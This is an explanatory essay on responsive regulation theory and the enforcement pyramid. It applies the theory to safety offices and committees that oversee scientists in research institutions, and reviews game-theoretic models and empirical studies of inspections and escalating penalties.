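# Responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid inside research organizations

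## Safety offices, committees and the scientists they oversee

Responsive regulation is a theory of rule enforcement in which the enforcer begins with persuasion, turns to sanctions when persuasion fails, and returns to persuasion when conduct improves. Its best-known statement is *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite wrote for government agencies that regulate business firms. Much safety enforcement, however, happens inside research organizations. Universities, hospitals and companies employ safety staff and appoint committees to hold their own scientists to the rules, and some artificial intelligence companies now have safety teams with a comparable job. These enforcers share an employer with the people they oversee and usually rank below them, so it is far from obvious that the theory applies to them.

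### From the regulator to the bench

In the United States, oversight begins with federal agencies, which influence research institutions through law and funding. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets rules for workplaces, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets rules for hazardous waste, and the Federal Select Agent Program controls who may possess certain pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and ricin. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, attaches guidelines to its grants. David Gillum, a biosafety officer for 28 years, counted five major sets of US biosafety rules in *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* (2023), an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. Only two, on bloodborne pathogens and on select agents, provide for criminal liability. The others are funding policies, which are weaker than they appear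 because an institution that breaks them does not always lose its funds.

Sometimes a university's safety office has no workplace safety regulator above it. The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, a federal investigation of a January 2010 accident, describes one such case. OSHA's rules did not cover employees of public universities in Texas, and the state had passed no law of its own to cover them. Texas Tech had written its laboratory safety plan voluntarily.

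The institution answers to the agencies and delegates the daily work to an internal compliance office or a committee. At a university, the office is usually called environment, health and safety, or EHS. Its staff inspect laboratories, train researchers, deal with hazardous waste and respond to spills and fires. Larger offices have health physicists to oversee radioactive materials and biosafety officers to oversee biological ones. According to *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals*, a biosafety officer also assesses risks, helps researchers write safety protocols and deals with upper management.

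Committees mostly review research before it starts, and some can suspend a project later. An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on people, and asks whether the risks are acceptable and whether participants have properly consented. An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) reviews experiments on animals. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA that researchers have combined from different sources. NIH guidelines have required funded institutions to set up IBCs since 1976, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Each IBC must have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Most IBCs also review other dangerous biological research, but NIH policy does not require them to, so an IBC may or may not review an experiment with an unmodified strain of Ebola.

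The next person in the chain is the principal investigator (PI), the scientist who runs the laboratory or study and is formally responsible for it. At a university, the PI is typically a professor. Most of the people who handle the chemicals and animals are the PI's students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians.

A PI's safety rule can fail to reach the students in the lab. At Texas Tech, two PIs had set a limit of 100 milligrams on the explosive compounds their group made. They told some students and assumed that the senior ones would tell the rest. None of the students the Chemical Safety Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. Two of them decided to make about 10 grams in a single batch, a hundred times the limit, without asking either PI. No written policy in the laboratory, the department or the university required them to ask. The compound detonated while one of them was stirring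 it, and he lost three fingers.

The PI, however, is ultimately responsible, and that responsibility can be criminal. Huising and Silbey (2013), in *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance*, describe the case of Sheri Sanji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles, who died of burns from a chemical that ignites in air. In 2011 prosecutors charged the professor who ran the laboratory with three felonies, including a failure to correct unsafe conditions. University safety staff had inspected his laboratory in October 2008, before the accident, and sent him a list of 31 findings. Many concerned signs, tags and first-aid kits, but the staff also noted that people were not wearing lab coats. The staff had relied on persuasion, reporting the problems to the person in charge.

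### Why scientists are hard to regulate

Scientists know things about their work that an inspector cannot easily check. *Governing Inside the Organization* (Gray and Silbey, 2014) draws on interviews with 281 people at 55 universities and on six years of fieldwork at one of them. Laboratory members regarded the university's safety staff as internal regulators, much like government inspectors. Professors tended to see both groups as obstacles, and often as incompetent. They argued that safety rules suit factories, where workers repeat the same operations, while a research chemist may perform an operation once, on a tiny scale, with a substance nobody has made before. One chemist concluded that the laws "really are not relevant" to such work.

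This argument has some merit. The Chemical Safety Board found that guidance on evaluating hazards came from industry and did not fully apply to academic laboratories. But the argument is also convenient for the people who make it, and Gray and Silbey observe that many of them had hardly ever met a regulator. Expertise in chemistry also does not guarantee expertise in its dangers. The injured student at Texas Tech was in his fifth year of graduate study, but he and his colleague assumed that large amounts of the compound would not explode when wet because they had found that small amounts would not.

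Overseers depend on what scientists choose to tell them. When Gillum ran a review committee, a researcher failed to report part of a plague project to it, and the omission came out only under questioning. He calls this a general weakness of institutional biosafety committees, which are only as good as the information they receive.

Enforcement also depends on the relative power of administrators and scientists. Tenure makes a professor hard to dismiss. A successful PI brings in grants on which the institution depends. If an administrator closes the laboratory, the loss is immediate and easy to count, while the benefit is an accident that does not happen. Gillum and Vogel (2026), in *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure*, give this asymmetry as one reason why biosafety comes second to productivity, funding and reputation. As a graduate student,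 Gillum learned in a biosafety officer's class that the person with the authority to shut down a laboratory in theory might not be the person able to do it in practice, and that tenured professors often got more leniency than other staff.

Grant money need not protect the scientist, because funders can attach conditions to it. After the Texas Tech explosion, the Department of Homeland Security, which had funded the work, began to require a research safety plan from the universities in its program. But the funder sets these conditions, not the EHS office.

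Universities are also what organization theorists call loosely coupled: their parts work with little coordination, so a policy the administration adopts may change little in any given laboratory. Loose coupling lets departments adapt to local needs and keeps a breakdown in one from bringing down the others. But Huising and Silbey write that what professors regard as academic freedom can look to a regulator like mismanagement or even anarchy. At Texas Tech, a chemical safety plan had been in place since 1997, and the PIs in the explosives work knew of it but had not read all of it. Inspectors frequently found violations in the chemistry laboratories and reported them to the PI and the department chair, but often nothing followed.

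### Persuasion, punishment and an old dispute

If a safety office in this position only persuades, people can ignore it. Texas Tech's EHS staff had no authority to close a laboratory and saw themselves as "consultants" to the departments, with the results just described. If the office punishes, it may lose the cooperation and information it cannot work without, since most of what happens in a laboratory happens when no inspector is there. Even mild measures can put cooperation at risk. Some PIs at Texas Tech saw a notice of violations to their chair as "building a case" against them.

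Gillum and Vogel report that researchers withhold information or delay contact with biosafety staff when they fear bad publicity, lost funding or political attention. Their account draws on surveys, workshops and a meeting of biosafety professionals, so it largely reflects the enforcers' view. It also concerns fear of outside scrutiny more than fear of the safety office. Still, a researcher who expects a report to lead to trouble has the same reason to keep quiet whether the trouble comes from outside or from the safety office.

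Scholars of business regulation had argued over a similar choice for decades. The sociologist Albert Reiss named the two sides "deterrence" and "compliance". The deterrence side goes back to Jeremy Bentham. Economists later simplified it to the claim that a firm obeys when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds what it would gain by disobeying. On this view, the remedy for lawbreaking is a larger penalty or more inspectors. The compliance side held that most businesses will obey if officials explain the rules and help them, and that threats make them less willing.

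According to Ayres and Braithwaite, most regulators belonged to the compliance camp and most scholars of regulation to the deterrence camp. The scholars suspected that industry had captured the regulators, who in turn thought the scholars had no idea how to get results. Braithwaite called the dispute barren in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*.

He based this view on fieldwork with executives and inspectors in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes. He found managers who cheated when they stood to gain, but also nursing home managers who agreed to costly improvements where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. These managers explained that it was the law or that it was good for the residents. Ayres and Braithwaite answer the objection that such people are protecting their reputations or enjoying their own virtue. They argue that if every motive counts as self-interest,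 then self-interest explains nothing, and an official still has to know which appeal will work on a particular person.

The same manager could be a profit-seeker on one occasion and a conscientious citizen on another, so neither persuasion nor punishment works as the only strategy. An official who always persuades will fail against the profit-seeker, while one who always punishes will insult the conscientious citizen, who then stops trying. Punishment is also expensive (a punitive mining inspectorate, they remark, spends more time in court than in mines), and it teaches an industry to look for loopholes, which officials then try to close with ever more detailed rules.

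Ayres and Braithwaite's solution was to base the official's response on the conduct of the regulated. The official cooperates first, gets tough with those who take advantage, and forgives them when they reform. This requires an enforcement pyramid, an ordered set of responses with mild and common ones at the base and severe and rare ones at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite held that the best strategy depends on context and history, and denied that they were offering a fixed program.

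The book succeeded partly because of its timing. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) points out that it appeared when one party wanted drastic deregulation and another wanted stricter enforcement, and that it gave something to each. The same post quotes Braithwaite's own explanation, which is that the theory made sense of evidence that "sometimes punishment works and sometimes it backfires" and that persuasion is equally unreliable.

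In the *Convergence* paper, Braithwaite advised relying heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This applies especially to laboratories, because research is close to the extreme case of such change. But he also thought persuasion works best when everyone knows the official could take harsher action, and university safety officers often lack that power.

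### A shared employer and a lower rank

Unlike a government inspector and a factory manager, a safety officer and a professor work for the same organization, which changes what each can do to the other. Huising (2015) studied safety staff at a university she calls Eastern. In *To Hive or to Hold?*, she contrasts them with independent doctors and lawyers, who can drop a client who will not listen. The officer and the scientist cannot "fire" each other. The scientist did not ask for the advice, may gain nothing from it, and can complain to managers, who may then change how the officer works.

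Safety staff who spoke to Gillum and Vogel said that raising a concern could damage their relationships within the institution, reduce their influence over decisions or earn them a reputation for being obstructive. Where they faced these risks, they softened, delayed or withheld their warnings. Responsive regulation assumes that enforcers are free to escalate, but some of these staff hesitated to speak.

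Differences in rank make enforcement harder. Huising distinguishes formal authority, the right to give an order, from manifest authority, the capacity to get people to obey it. A safety officer can have plenty of formal authority but little manifest authority. For example, an administrator told Gray and Silbey's team about a professor who pried up a cracked floor tile in his office, discovered asbestos and called EHS. Something went wrong between them, and he threw the staff out. The EHS staff decided to seal the office and keep him out of it for a week. The administrator sent the facilities department instead, whose workers sealed the floor, and the professor was holding meetings there that same afternoon.

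Reporting lines can make up for some of this. Before the explosion, Texas Tech's EHS office belonged to the facilities office and reported to the vice president for administration and finance, who had no direct authority over faculty. Afterward the university moved it under the vice president for research, who controls internal research funds. Gillum and Vogel add that some biosafety staff with no formal authority still shape decisions because researchers trust them, although this influence is uneven and hard to sustain across an organization. A state agency can usually carry out a threat to revoke a licence itself, subject to the courts, whereas a safety officer's threat to close a laboratory often depends on a dean or vice president. The professor who runs the laboratory may also know the dean better than the safety officer does.

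## Why escalating sanctions can secure compliance

Two arguments support the advice to cooperate first, get tough with cheats and forgive those who reform. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) assumes that firms care only about their costs, while Braithwaite assumed that people in firms also care about obeying the law and doing their jobs well. Both arguments need an enforcer who can carry out a threat, which many safety officers cannot do alone.

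### Regulation as a repeated game

Scholz treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by exploiting the other, but both do badly if both try it. In each round the firm complies or evades, and the regulator is flexible or strict. A flexible regulator inspects lightly, overlooks trivial violations and accepts cheaper ways of reaching a rule's goal, while a strict one searches for violations and punishes them all. Neither side knows the other's choice until the round is over.

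The firm's four possible payoffs have standard names: temptation (T), reward (R), punishment (P) and sucker (S), with T > R > P > S. Some convenient numbers are:

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Firm evades | T = 5 | P = 1 |

In a single round the firm should evade, because evading earns it 5 rather than 3 if the regulator is not strict, and 1 rather than 0 if it is. The regulator's payoffs have the same order. It does best by being strict with a firm that complies, because it then gets both the firm's voluntary efforts and compliance with the letter of the rule. So the firm evades, the regulator is strict, and both get P, although both would prefer R.

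Scholz illustrated his argument with two air pollution cases in California. In one, the firm and the agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have, at a lower cost. In the other, they fought for years, and the firm then installed the smallest device the law allowed and ran it badly. He estimated that the first case removed roughly 100 tons of pollution a year for about $2 million, and the second at best 75 tons for over $3 million.

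Repetition can get both sides out of this trap. Suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat. It is flexible in the first round, then strict with a firm that evaded in the previous round and flexible with one that complied. The firm now has to weigh what it gains by evading in this round against strict treatment in the next. Let d be the weight it gives the next round relative to this one, which combines the ordinary discount on future money with the probability that there will be a next round.

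A firm that always complies earns R in every round:

R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d)

A firm that always evades earns T once and P ever after, which comes to T + dP/(1 − d). Multiplying both totals by (1 − d) and rearranging shows that compliance is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

A subtler firm evades in one round, complies in the next, and then evades again. It earns T while the regulator is flexible and S while the regulator punishes the last evasion, for a total of (T + dS)/(1 − d²). Compliance is at least as good as this when

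d ≥ (T − R)/(R − S)

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proved that if neither constant evasion nor alternating beats steady compliance against tit-for-tat, no other strategy does. Both conditions must therefore hold. With the numbers in the table, the thresholds are 1/2 and 2/3, so d must be at least 2/3. At d = 0.6, for example, steady compliance earns 7.5 and constant evasion only 6.5, but alternating earns about 7.8. A regulator who checked only the first threshold would wrongly expect this firm to comply.

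Forgiveness can give even a firm with no conscience a reason to return to compliance. A firm that evaded last time will meet a strict regulator this time whatever it does. If it returns to compliance, it gets S once and R from then on. If it keeps evading, it gets P forever. Returning is the better choice when d is at least (P − S)/(R − S), which is 1/3 here. But if the regulator never forgave, a returning firm would get S in every round and would do better to keep evading. Scholz therefore warned that permanent blacklists deter minor cheating but give firms that are already evading no reason to reform.

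In the California example, the threshold for d was 0.5. Scholz inferred a d of 0.8 from the average industrial company's cost of capital, about 20 percent a year, so all but the most hard-pressed firms should comply. The example is only illustrative because two of the four payoffs were hypothetical.

The model is more useful for working out what changes the threshold. In another of Scholz's examples, the threshold starts at 0.67. It falls to 0.23 if the regulator lets cooperative firms save 10 percent of their costs by using cheaper methods. If the regulator instead asks cooperative firms for $150 more, on top of costs of $9,400, the threshold rises to 0.92, and few firms will cooperate. A heavier fine that falls equally on everyone does not change the thresholds, because they depend only on the differences between payoffs. By this logic, a safety office that writes up careful and careless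 laboratories in the same way gains little by making the write-ups harsher.

### Braithwaite's six postulates

Braithwaite reached the same strategy from the fieldwork that had convinced him managers have mixed motives. His other five postulates are these: persuasion alone invites abuse; heavy punishment destroys goodwill; it costs too much; it leads an industry to organize resistance; and enforcers must rely on persuasion where technology changes faster than the rules.

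Tit-for-tat suits these premises because it reserves punishment for those who cheat, which also reassures everyone else that they are not foolish to comply. Braithwaite wanted forgiveness to build a commitment to future compliance, whereas in Scholz's model it makes compliance advantageous.

The fieldwork suggested that escalating sanctions also help inspectors get information. Ayres and Braithwaite describe safety directors in coal mines and nursing directors in nursing homes who took an inspector aside, pointed out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and asked the inspector to insist on a repair. Inspectors heard much more of this when they came as friendly persuaders than when they came as tough enforcers. But informants also talked because they expected those who cooperated to be punished last, and they would have no such reason if the agency never punished anyone. This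 matters in laboratories, where safety officers depend heavily on what people choose to tell them.

Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that enforcers should keep the threat in the background. They cite a review of more than 50 studies in which rewards, surveillance and deadlines often weakened people's motivation once the pressure was gone. Much of this research was on children and college students, so it is at best only suggestive evidence about executives or professors.

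Two opposed accounts of human motives lead to the same strategy. This is somewhat reassuring, because an inspector rarely knows which motive is at work, but it is not evidence that the strategy succeeds.

### From two responses to a pyramid

Tit-for-tat gives the regulator only two responses. Ayres and Braithwaite replaced the strict one with a series of increasingly severe sanctions. In their example of an enforcement pyramid, the regulator begins with persuasion, and most cases end there. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, prosecutes, suspends the firm's licence, and finally revokes it. A firm that reforms moves back down the pyramid. The steps vary by field.

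Braithwaite (2018), in *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, argued that enforcers should normally start with dialogue, even after a serious offence, unless there is a compelling reason not to, such as an offender who vows to attack the victim again. By the same reasoning, a safety officer who found an experiment about to explode would stop it first and talk afterward.

A single severe sanction can't replace all these steps because hardly anyone will use it. A smaller sanction that people are willing to impose can deter better. Suppose a violation gains a laboratory 1.5 units of time or money. If a sanction takes away 100 units but the enforcer uses it in only 1 percent of cases, the expected loss is 1 unit, so the laboratory still gains on average. If a sanction takes away 2 units and the enforcer uses it in 80 percent of cases, the expected loss is 1.6 units, which is more than the laboratory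 gains.

Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator whose only effective power is to take a television station off the air. Politicians and the public would tolerate this only after an extraordinary offence, so the station can otherwise ignore the threat. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott uses the term "broken pyramid" for an arrangement with a large gap between warnings and the next sanction. He contrasts it with Ireland's Consumer Protection Act of 2007, under which the regulator can issue compliance notices, obtain written undertakings, seek prohibition orders and impose fixed payments before prosecuting.

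A graded set of sanctions also helps deter stalling. A firm that expects to negotiate has a reason to put off compliance, since delay saves money and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite propose answering delay with higher penalties and more frequent inspections, so that waiting becomes expensive.

Rewards could in principle replace sanctions in the middle of the pyramid. Braithwaite (2002), in *Rewards and Regulation*, argued against this because it creates a moral hazard, giving people a reason to resist persuasion so that they get the reward. He made an exception for praise and letters of recognition, which he thought secured compliance fairly reliably.

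Some enforcers have no formal sanctions. Scott reports that Britain's prisons inspectorate, its ombudsman and its National Audit Office could not punish the public bodies they oversaw. They advised, sometimes warned, and then used the press to shame those that still broke the rules. He considers this a makeshift solution, and it depends on journalists taking an interest. A university safety office without sanctions can hardly use the press against its own employer, so its nearest substitute is a report to a dean or vice president.

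Lawyers object that the pyramid treats similar cases differently. Two firms can commit the same violation, and the one that argues with the inspector gets the larger penalty. Scott answers that regulators should publish their enforcement policies and practices, which makes the difference in treatment predictable but does not remove it. The objection is awkward for universities, where tenured professors may already get more leniency than other staff. Their colleagues may have trouble telling a responsive safety office from one that plays favourites.

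### Big guns that nobody fires

Ayres and Braithwaite went further and proposed that a more severe top sanction makes persuasion work better. They called agencies that combine gentle manners with great power "benign big guns". The idea came from a study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies by Braithwaite and the criminologist Peter Grabosky. When the researchers grouped the agencies statistically by how they enforced the law, one distinct group included the Reserve Bank, which could take over other banks, the Broadcasting Tribunal, which could revoke licences, and the regulators who could halt production on an oil rig. The core members of this group hardly ever used these powers or prosecuted anyone.

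Braithwaite conjectured that firms settle matters at the bottom of the pyramid because they know how high it goes. He acknowledged that the data could not show how effective the agencies were, so the pattern has other possible explanations. An agency may leave a power unused because using it is politically impossible, or because the industry has captured the agency. These explanations are hard to tell apart in the case of the Broadcasting Tribunal. It is listed among the benign big guns, but the book also gives taking a station off the air as an example of a sanction too drastic to use. In 1987 the tribunal's chairman called it "a toothless tiger" because of gaps in its legislation.

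Regulators can sometimes secure compliance by seeming more powerful than they are. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss Keith Hawkins's research on British water pollution inspectors. Because the courts imposed trivial fines, the inspectors talked about the humiliation of appearing in court and tried to make prosecution seem inevitable. This works only until a determined firm calls their bluff. In a university, a professor who knows the dean well could do that quickly.

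Braithwaite later narrowed the claim in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014). Erica Chenoweth and her colleagues had found that nonviolent resistance to governments was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and was less effective when a violent wing accompanied it. If a harsher top sanction always helped, the capacity for violence should have strengthened these movements. Braithwaite accepted that this refuted the benign big gun idea as a general theory of social life. Closing a laboratory differs greatly from armed struggle, but the finding removes any presumption that more severity at the top is better. In 2018 he also conceded that the evidence that deterrence reduces crime is thin. Studies of inspectors and firms provide a more direct test.

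### Self-regulation with an outside backstop

The enforcement pyramid applies to individual firms. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a second pyramid, of regulatory strategies, for whole industries. At the base, the government lets an industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses this freedom, the government moves to enforced self-regulation, then to detailed commands with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and finally to commands with automatic punishment. The prospect of losing self-regulation gives an industry association a reason to discipline its members.

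Under enforced self-regulation, each firm writes rules for its own circumstances and submits them to the regulator, who approves them or sends them back. The firm also sets up an independent internal group to enforce the rules. Government inspectors mainly check that this group is independent and tough enough, and the state can punish violations of the firm's own rules.

The case for this arrangement is that insiders can be better inspectors. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, Braithwaite found that headquarters sent inspectors twice a year without warning, normally three people for more than a week. The government sent one person for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. Insiders can also use methods that outsiders can't. A quality manager who suspected his laboratory of ignoring bad test results slipped in understrength samples to see whether the staff would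 report them, which government inspectors had no legal authority to do.

Insiders may be more capable, but they are not necessarily more willing, and their managers can overrule them. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore require the head of the compliance group to tell the regulator whenever management overruled one of the group's directives, and would make it a crime not to. This part of the theory comes closest to describing a university safety office. The reporting duty makes up for the insider's low rank by adding a link to an outside agency with its own power.

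### Third parties and capture

In the Australian study, agencies were less likely to prosecute when they regulated few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back regularly, and hired inspectors from that industry. Scholz's model predicts cooperation under these conditions because the two sides expect to meet again. But a regulator is also most likely to fall under the industry's influence under these conditions. Governments often respond by rotating inspectors, which makes such influence less likely but also breaks up the relationships that cooperation depends on.

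Ayres and Braithwaite regard only some of this influence as harmful. A regulator who comes to care about firms' costs may stop harassing those that comply, which benefits both sides. The harm comes when the regulator stays friendly while a firm cheats. By this standard, a safety officer who sympathizes with scientists is captured only if the officer also overlooks their evasions.

Their alternative to rotation is to bring in a third party, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control. The third party would see all the regulator's information, sit in on negotiations, and have the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. A firm that wanted to buy leniency would then have to win over the third party too. If there were several such groups, and each cost as much to win over as the regulator, the price would rise with every group.

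Third parties can be captured themselves, or prefer a public fight to a workable settlement. Ayres and Braithwaite expected groups with real influence to behave more reasonably than groups that regulators shut out, but they described their case as purely theoretical. Scholz later compared 34 American states and found evidence against them, since workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that weak enforcement may have caused the involvement, which Scholz had measured by counting workers' complaints.

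In a laboratory, the natural third parties are the students and technicians exposed to the hazards. They often know more than the safety office. But Ayres and Braithwaite warn that the arrangement fails where the weaker party has no power base, and a student who needs the PI's support to graduate has very little power.

### Five conditions

The theory needs five things: repeated dealings, observable conduct, graded sanctions, a credible top sanction, and an enforcer independent enough to use it.

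Without repeated dealings, d is zero and a self-interested firm evades. Ayres and Braithwaite's example is a traveller who breaks customs rules in a country he will not visit again. A researcher who is about to leave their organization has a similar incentive.

A delay in finding out what a firm did acts like a longer round. Scholz calculated that if a round lasts two years instead of one, a d of 0.8 falls to 0.64. With the payoffs in the table, where the threshold is 2/3, this delay alone is enough to make a compliant firm cheat. Finding out quickly is hard in laboratories, because much of the work happens with no inspector present.

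Graded sanctions let the enforcer respond to each violation with a penalty large enough to outweigh the gain and small enough for others to accept. A safety office that can only send an email or request that the laboratory be closed does not have graded sanctions.

The top sanction must be believable, and it must also work on people whom no penalty will deter. Regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented interference so much that they lost their businesses rather than comply. The enforcer has to be able to stop such people from carrying on the activity at all.

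Finally, the enforcer must not gain too much from leniency. In Scholz's pollution example, if political support for a flexible approach is worth as much to the agency as 26 tons of pollution removed, the agency does best by being flexible whatever the firm does, so the firm can evade in every round. A safety officer is in much the same position if they would lose the administration's support by being strict with a successful PI.

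## What studies of inspectors and firms show

Researchers have tested different parts of responsive regulation in nursing homes, factories, power plants and large companies. Evidence that inspections reduce injuries is not evidence that escalating penalties work better than fixed ones, and escalation could be the better policy even if few inspectors use it.

### Do inspections and penalties work?

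Braithwaite tested the deterrence view himself in an industry he knew well. Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, interviewed the chief executives of 410 Australian nursing homes after government teams had rated the homes on 31 standards of care. They chose nursing homes because deterrence was most likely to work there. The average home had about 40 employees and few middle managers, so an executive who feared punishment could act on that fear.

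The theory they tested predicts that compliance rises with the expected loss from breaking the rules:

expected loss = chance of detection × chance of a sanction once detected × severity of the sanction

The executives estimated both chances for a home that kept failing six standards. They rated severity on a scale where losing federal money for new residents counted as 1. For the loss of all federal funding, their estimates of the two chances averaged 0.76 and 0.42, and the median severity was 5. Multiplying these gives an expected loss of about 1.6. Braithwaite and Makkai did this calculation for five sanctions, including prosecution and the loss of the home's licence, and added up the results.

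The total had almost no correlation with the inspectors' ratings (−0.01). Only one of the separate beliefs that went into it correlated significantly with compliance. Executives who thought the state government would probably discover violations ran slightly more compliant homes (a correlation of 0.10). This is odd, because the federal government had taken over most of the inspecting by then, and answers to the same question about federal detection did not predict compliance. Braithwaite and Makkai checked 17 correlations for each measure of compliance, so one weak association could easily be due to chance.

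They then looked for a group of executives whom deterrence did affect, testing those who had given sanctions some thought, those who were unemotional, those who did not believe in the standards, and the 64 who owned all or part of their homes. None of these groups fitted the theory any better. Among the owners, even the perceived severity of a year in jail made no difference.

The study has several weaknesses. It measured beliefs and compliance at about the same time, and some executives admitted that their estimates were wild guesses. Braithwaite and Makkai also lacked good data on how much a home saved by not complying. A more important limit for responsive regulation is that every home faced the same federal sanctions, so the study compares executives who feared them more with executives who feared them less. It cannot show what would have happened if the government had had no sanctions,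 and the idea of the benign big gun depends on that comparison.

Studies of actual inspections are more encouraging. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces that safety inspectors had selected at random with 409 similar workplaces they had not selected. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent in the inspected group relative to the other, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The uncertainty is considerable, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall in injury rates, about 2 to about 18 percent, excludes zero. Levine and colleagues found no sign that the inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business.

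Workplaces were selected for inspection at random, but the researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the pool, so they had to find matches for the inspected ones and the comparison was not fully random. The US Department of Labor therefore rated the study's causal evidence as moderate, although it noted that the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand. The study also can't separate the effect of an inspector's advice from the effect of a possible fine.

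A trial in India had a more disappointing result, as extra inspections of plants raised compliance only slightly. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial, which the researchers ran with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. The regulator had the power to close a polluting plant or cut off its utilities. The trial covered 960 plants, according to a summary of the same title from J-PAL, the research centre behind it. The researchers randomly assigned 481 of them to extra inspections, which brought the schedule to about three visits a year, more than twice the number that the comparison plants received.

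Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. The regulator could not choose which of the 481 plants got the extra visits, and these visits found fewer extreme polluters than the ones inspectors chose themselves. When the regulator could choose, it visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimated from a model that the regulator's chosen inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would, despite inspectors' poor information about how much each plant polluted.

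The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The comparison firms in California had gone at least two years without an inspection before they entered the study, while those in Gujarat still received the regulator's ordinary visits. A first visit after a long gap may have more effect than an additional visit to a plant that inspectors already had reason to leave alone.

Penalties have a weaker record than inspections. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a review of research on what deters companies from breaking the law, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) pooled 10 studies of punitive sanctions and found no significant effect on offending by companies, according to a US government summary of the same title from CrimeSolutions. All 10 studies were cross-sectional, comparing companies at a single point in time. Such studies have trouble detecting deterrence, since agencies punish the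 companies that offend most. Studies that follow the same companies for years are better suited to testing responsive regulation, a theory about what happens after a first warning. Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) review these studies in *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*.

Governments have nevertheless relied on severe penalties. Australia and several other countries drastically raised their penalties for cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up a market. Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *Deterrence and the Impact of Calculative Thinking on Business Compliance*, attribute these increases to the assumption that firms weigh the costs and gains of breaking the law, which the nursing home executives do not seem to have done.

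### Do escalating penalties beat fixed ones?

A second review by much the same team appears to support the pyramid. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies and sorted them by whether they tested laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policies such as inspections, or a combination of these. Used alone, regulatory policies were the only approach that significantly reduced offending by companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues compared this result to responsive regulation.

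But an agency can combine inspections, training and fines without using them in any particular order. If it fined every violator on the first visit and offered a training course the same afternoon, that would count as a combination but would be nothing like a pyramid. *In Search of Donald Campbell*, Braithwaite's (2016) response to the review, calls its conclusions credible within the limits of the data but acknowledges that the review left open what kind of mixture works and how to combine punishment with persuasion. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which grades research reviews, has low confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues' review but high confidence in the 2014 one. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) published a *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* for an update, which the Initiative still lists as ongoing.

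The most direct comparison of escalating and fixed penalties comes from air pollution. Under the US Clean Air Act, the EPA classes each industrial plant as in compliance, a regular violator or a high priority violator. The last category is for serious or repeated violations. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated what this system achieves. The working paper by Blundell and colleagues gives the details, which come from records on 107,705 plants between 2007 and 2013. In an average quarter, the plants fared as follows:

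| | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine, counting plants that paid nothing | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |

This looks a good deal like an enforcement pyramid. Only 4.2 percent of plants spent even one quarter near the top, as high priority violators, and most violators pay no fine in a given quarter. Plants can also move back down. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that became a high priority violator in 2011, after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open and a pipeline leaked benzene. When the refinery had another minor release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, regulators doubled the fine because of its status. They returned it to ordinary scrutiny in 2013, after it had invested twice in pollution control.

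The averages alone do not show that escalation works, since high priority violators may commit worse violations. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which a violating plant decides each quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment or put up with more inspections and fines. They inferred the plants' costs from what the plants did. In one version of the model, an investment cost a plant the equivalent of a fine of about $480,000, and a quarter as a high priority violator cost it the equivalent of a $10,900 fine, on top of any actual fines. Part of this second cost may be reputational. The EPA kept a list of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems, and after reporters obtained and published it, local politicians and environmental groups took an interest in the plants.

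They then used the model to simulate a system without escalation, in which regular and high priority violators paid the same fines. If total fines stayed constant, pollution damage rose by 164 percent. To hold the damage constant, the EPA would have had to raise fines by 519 percent.

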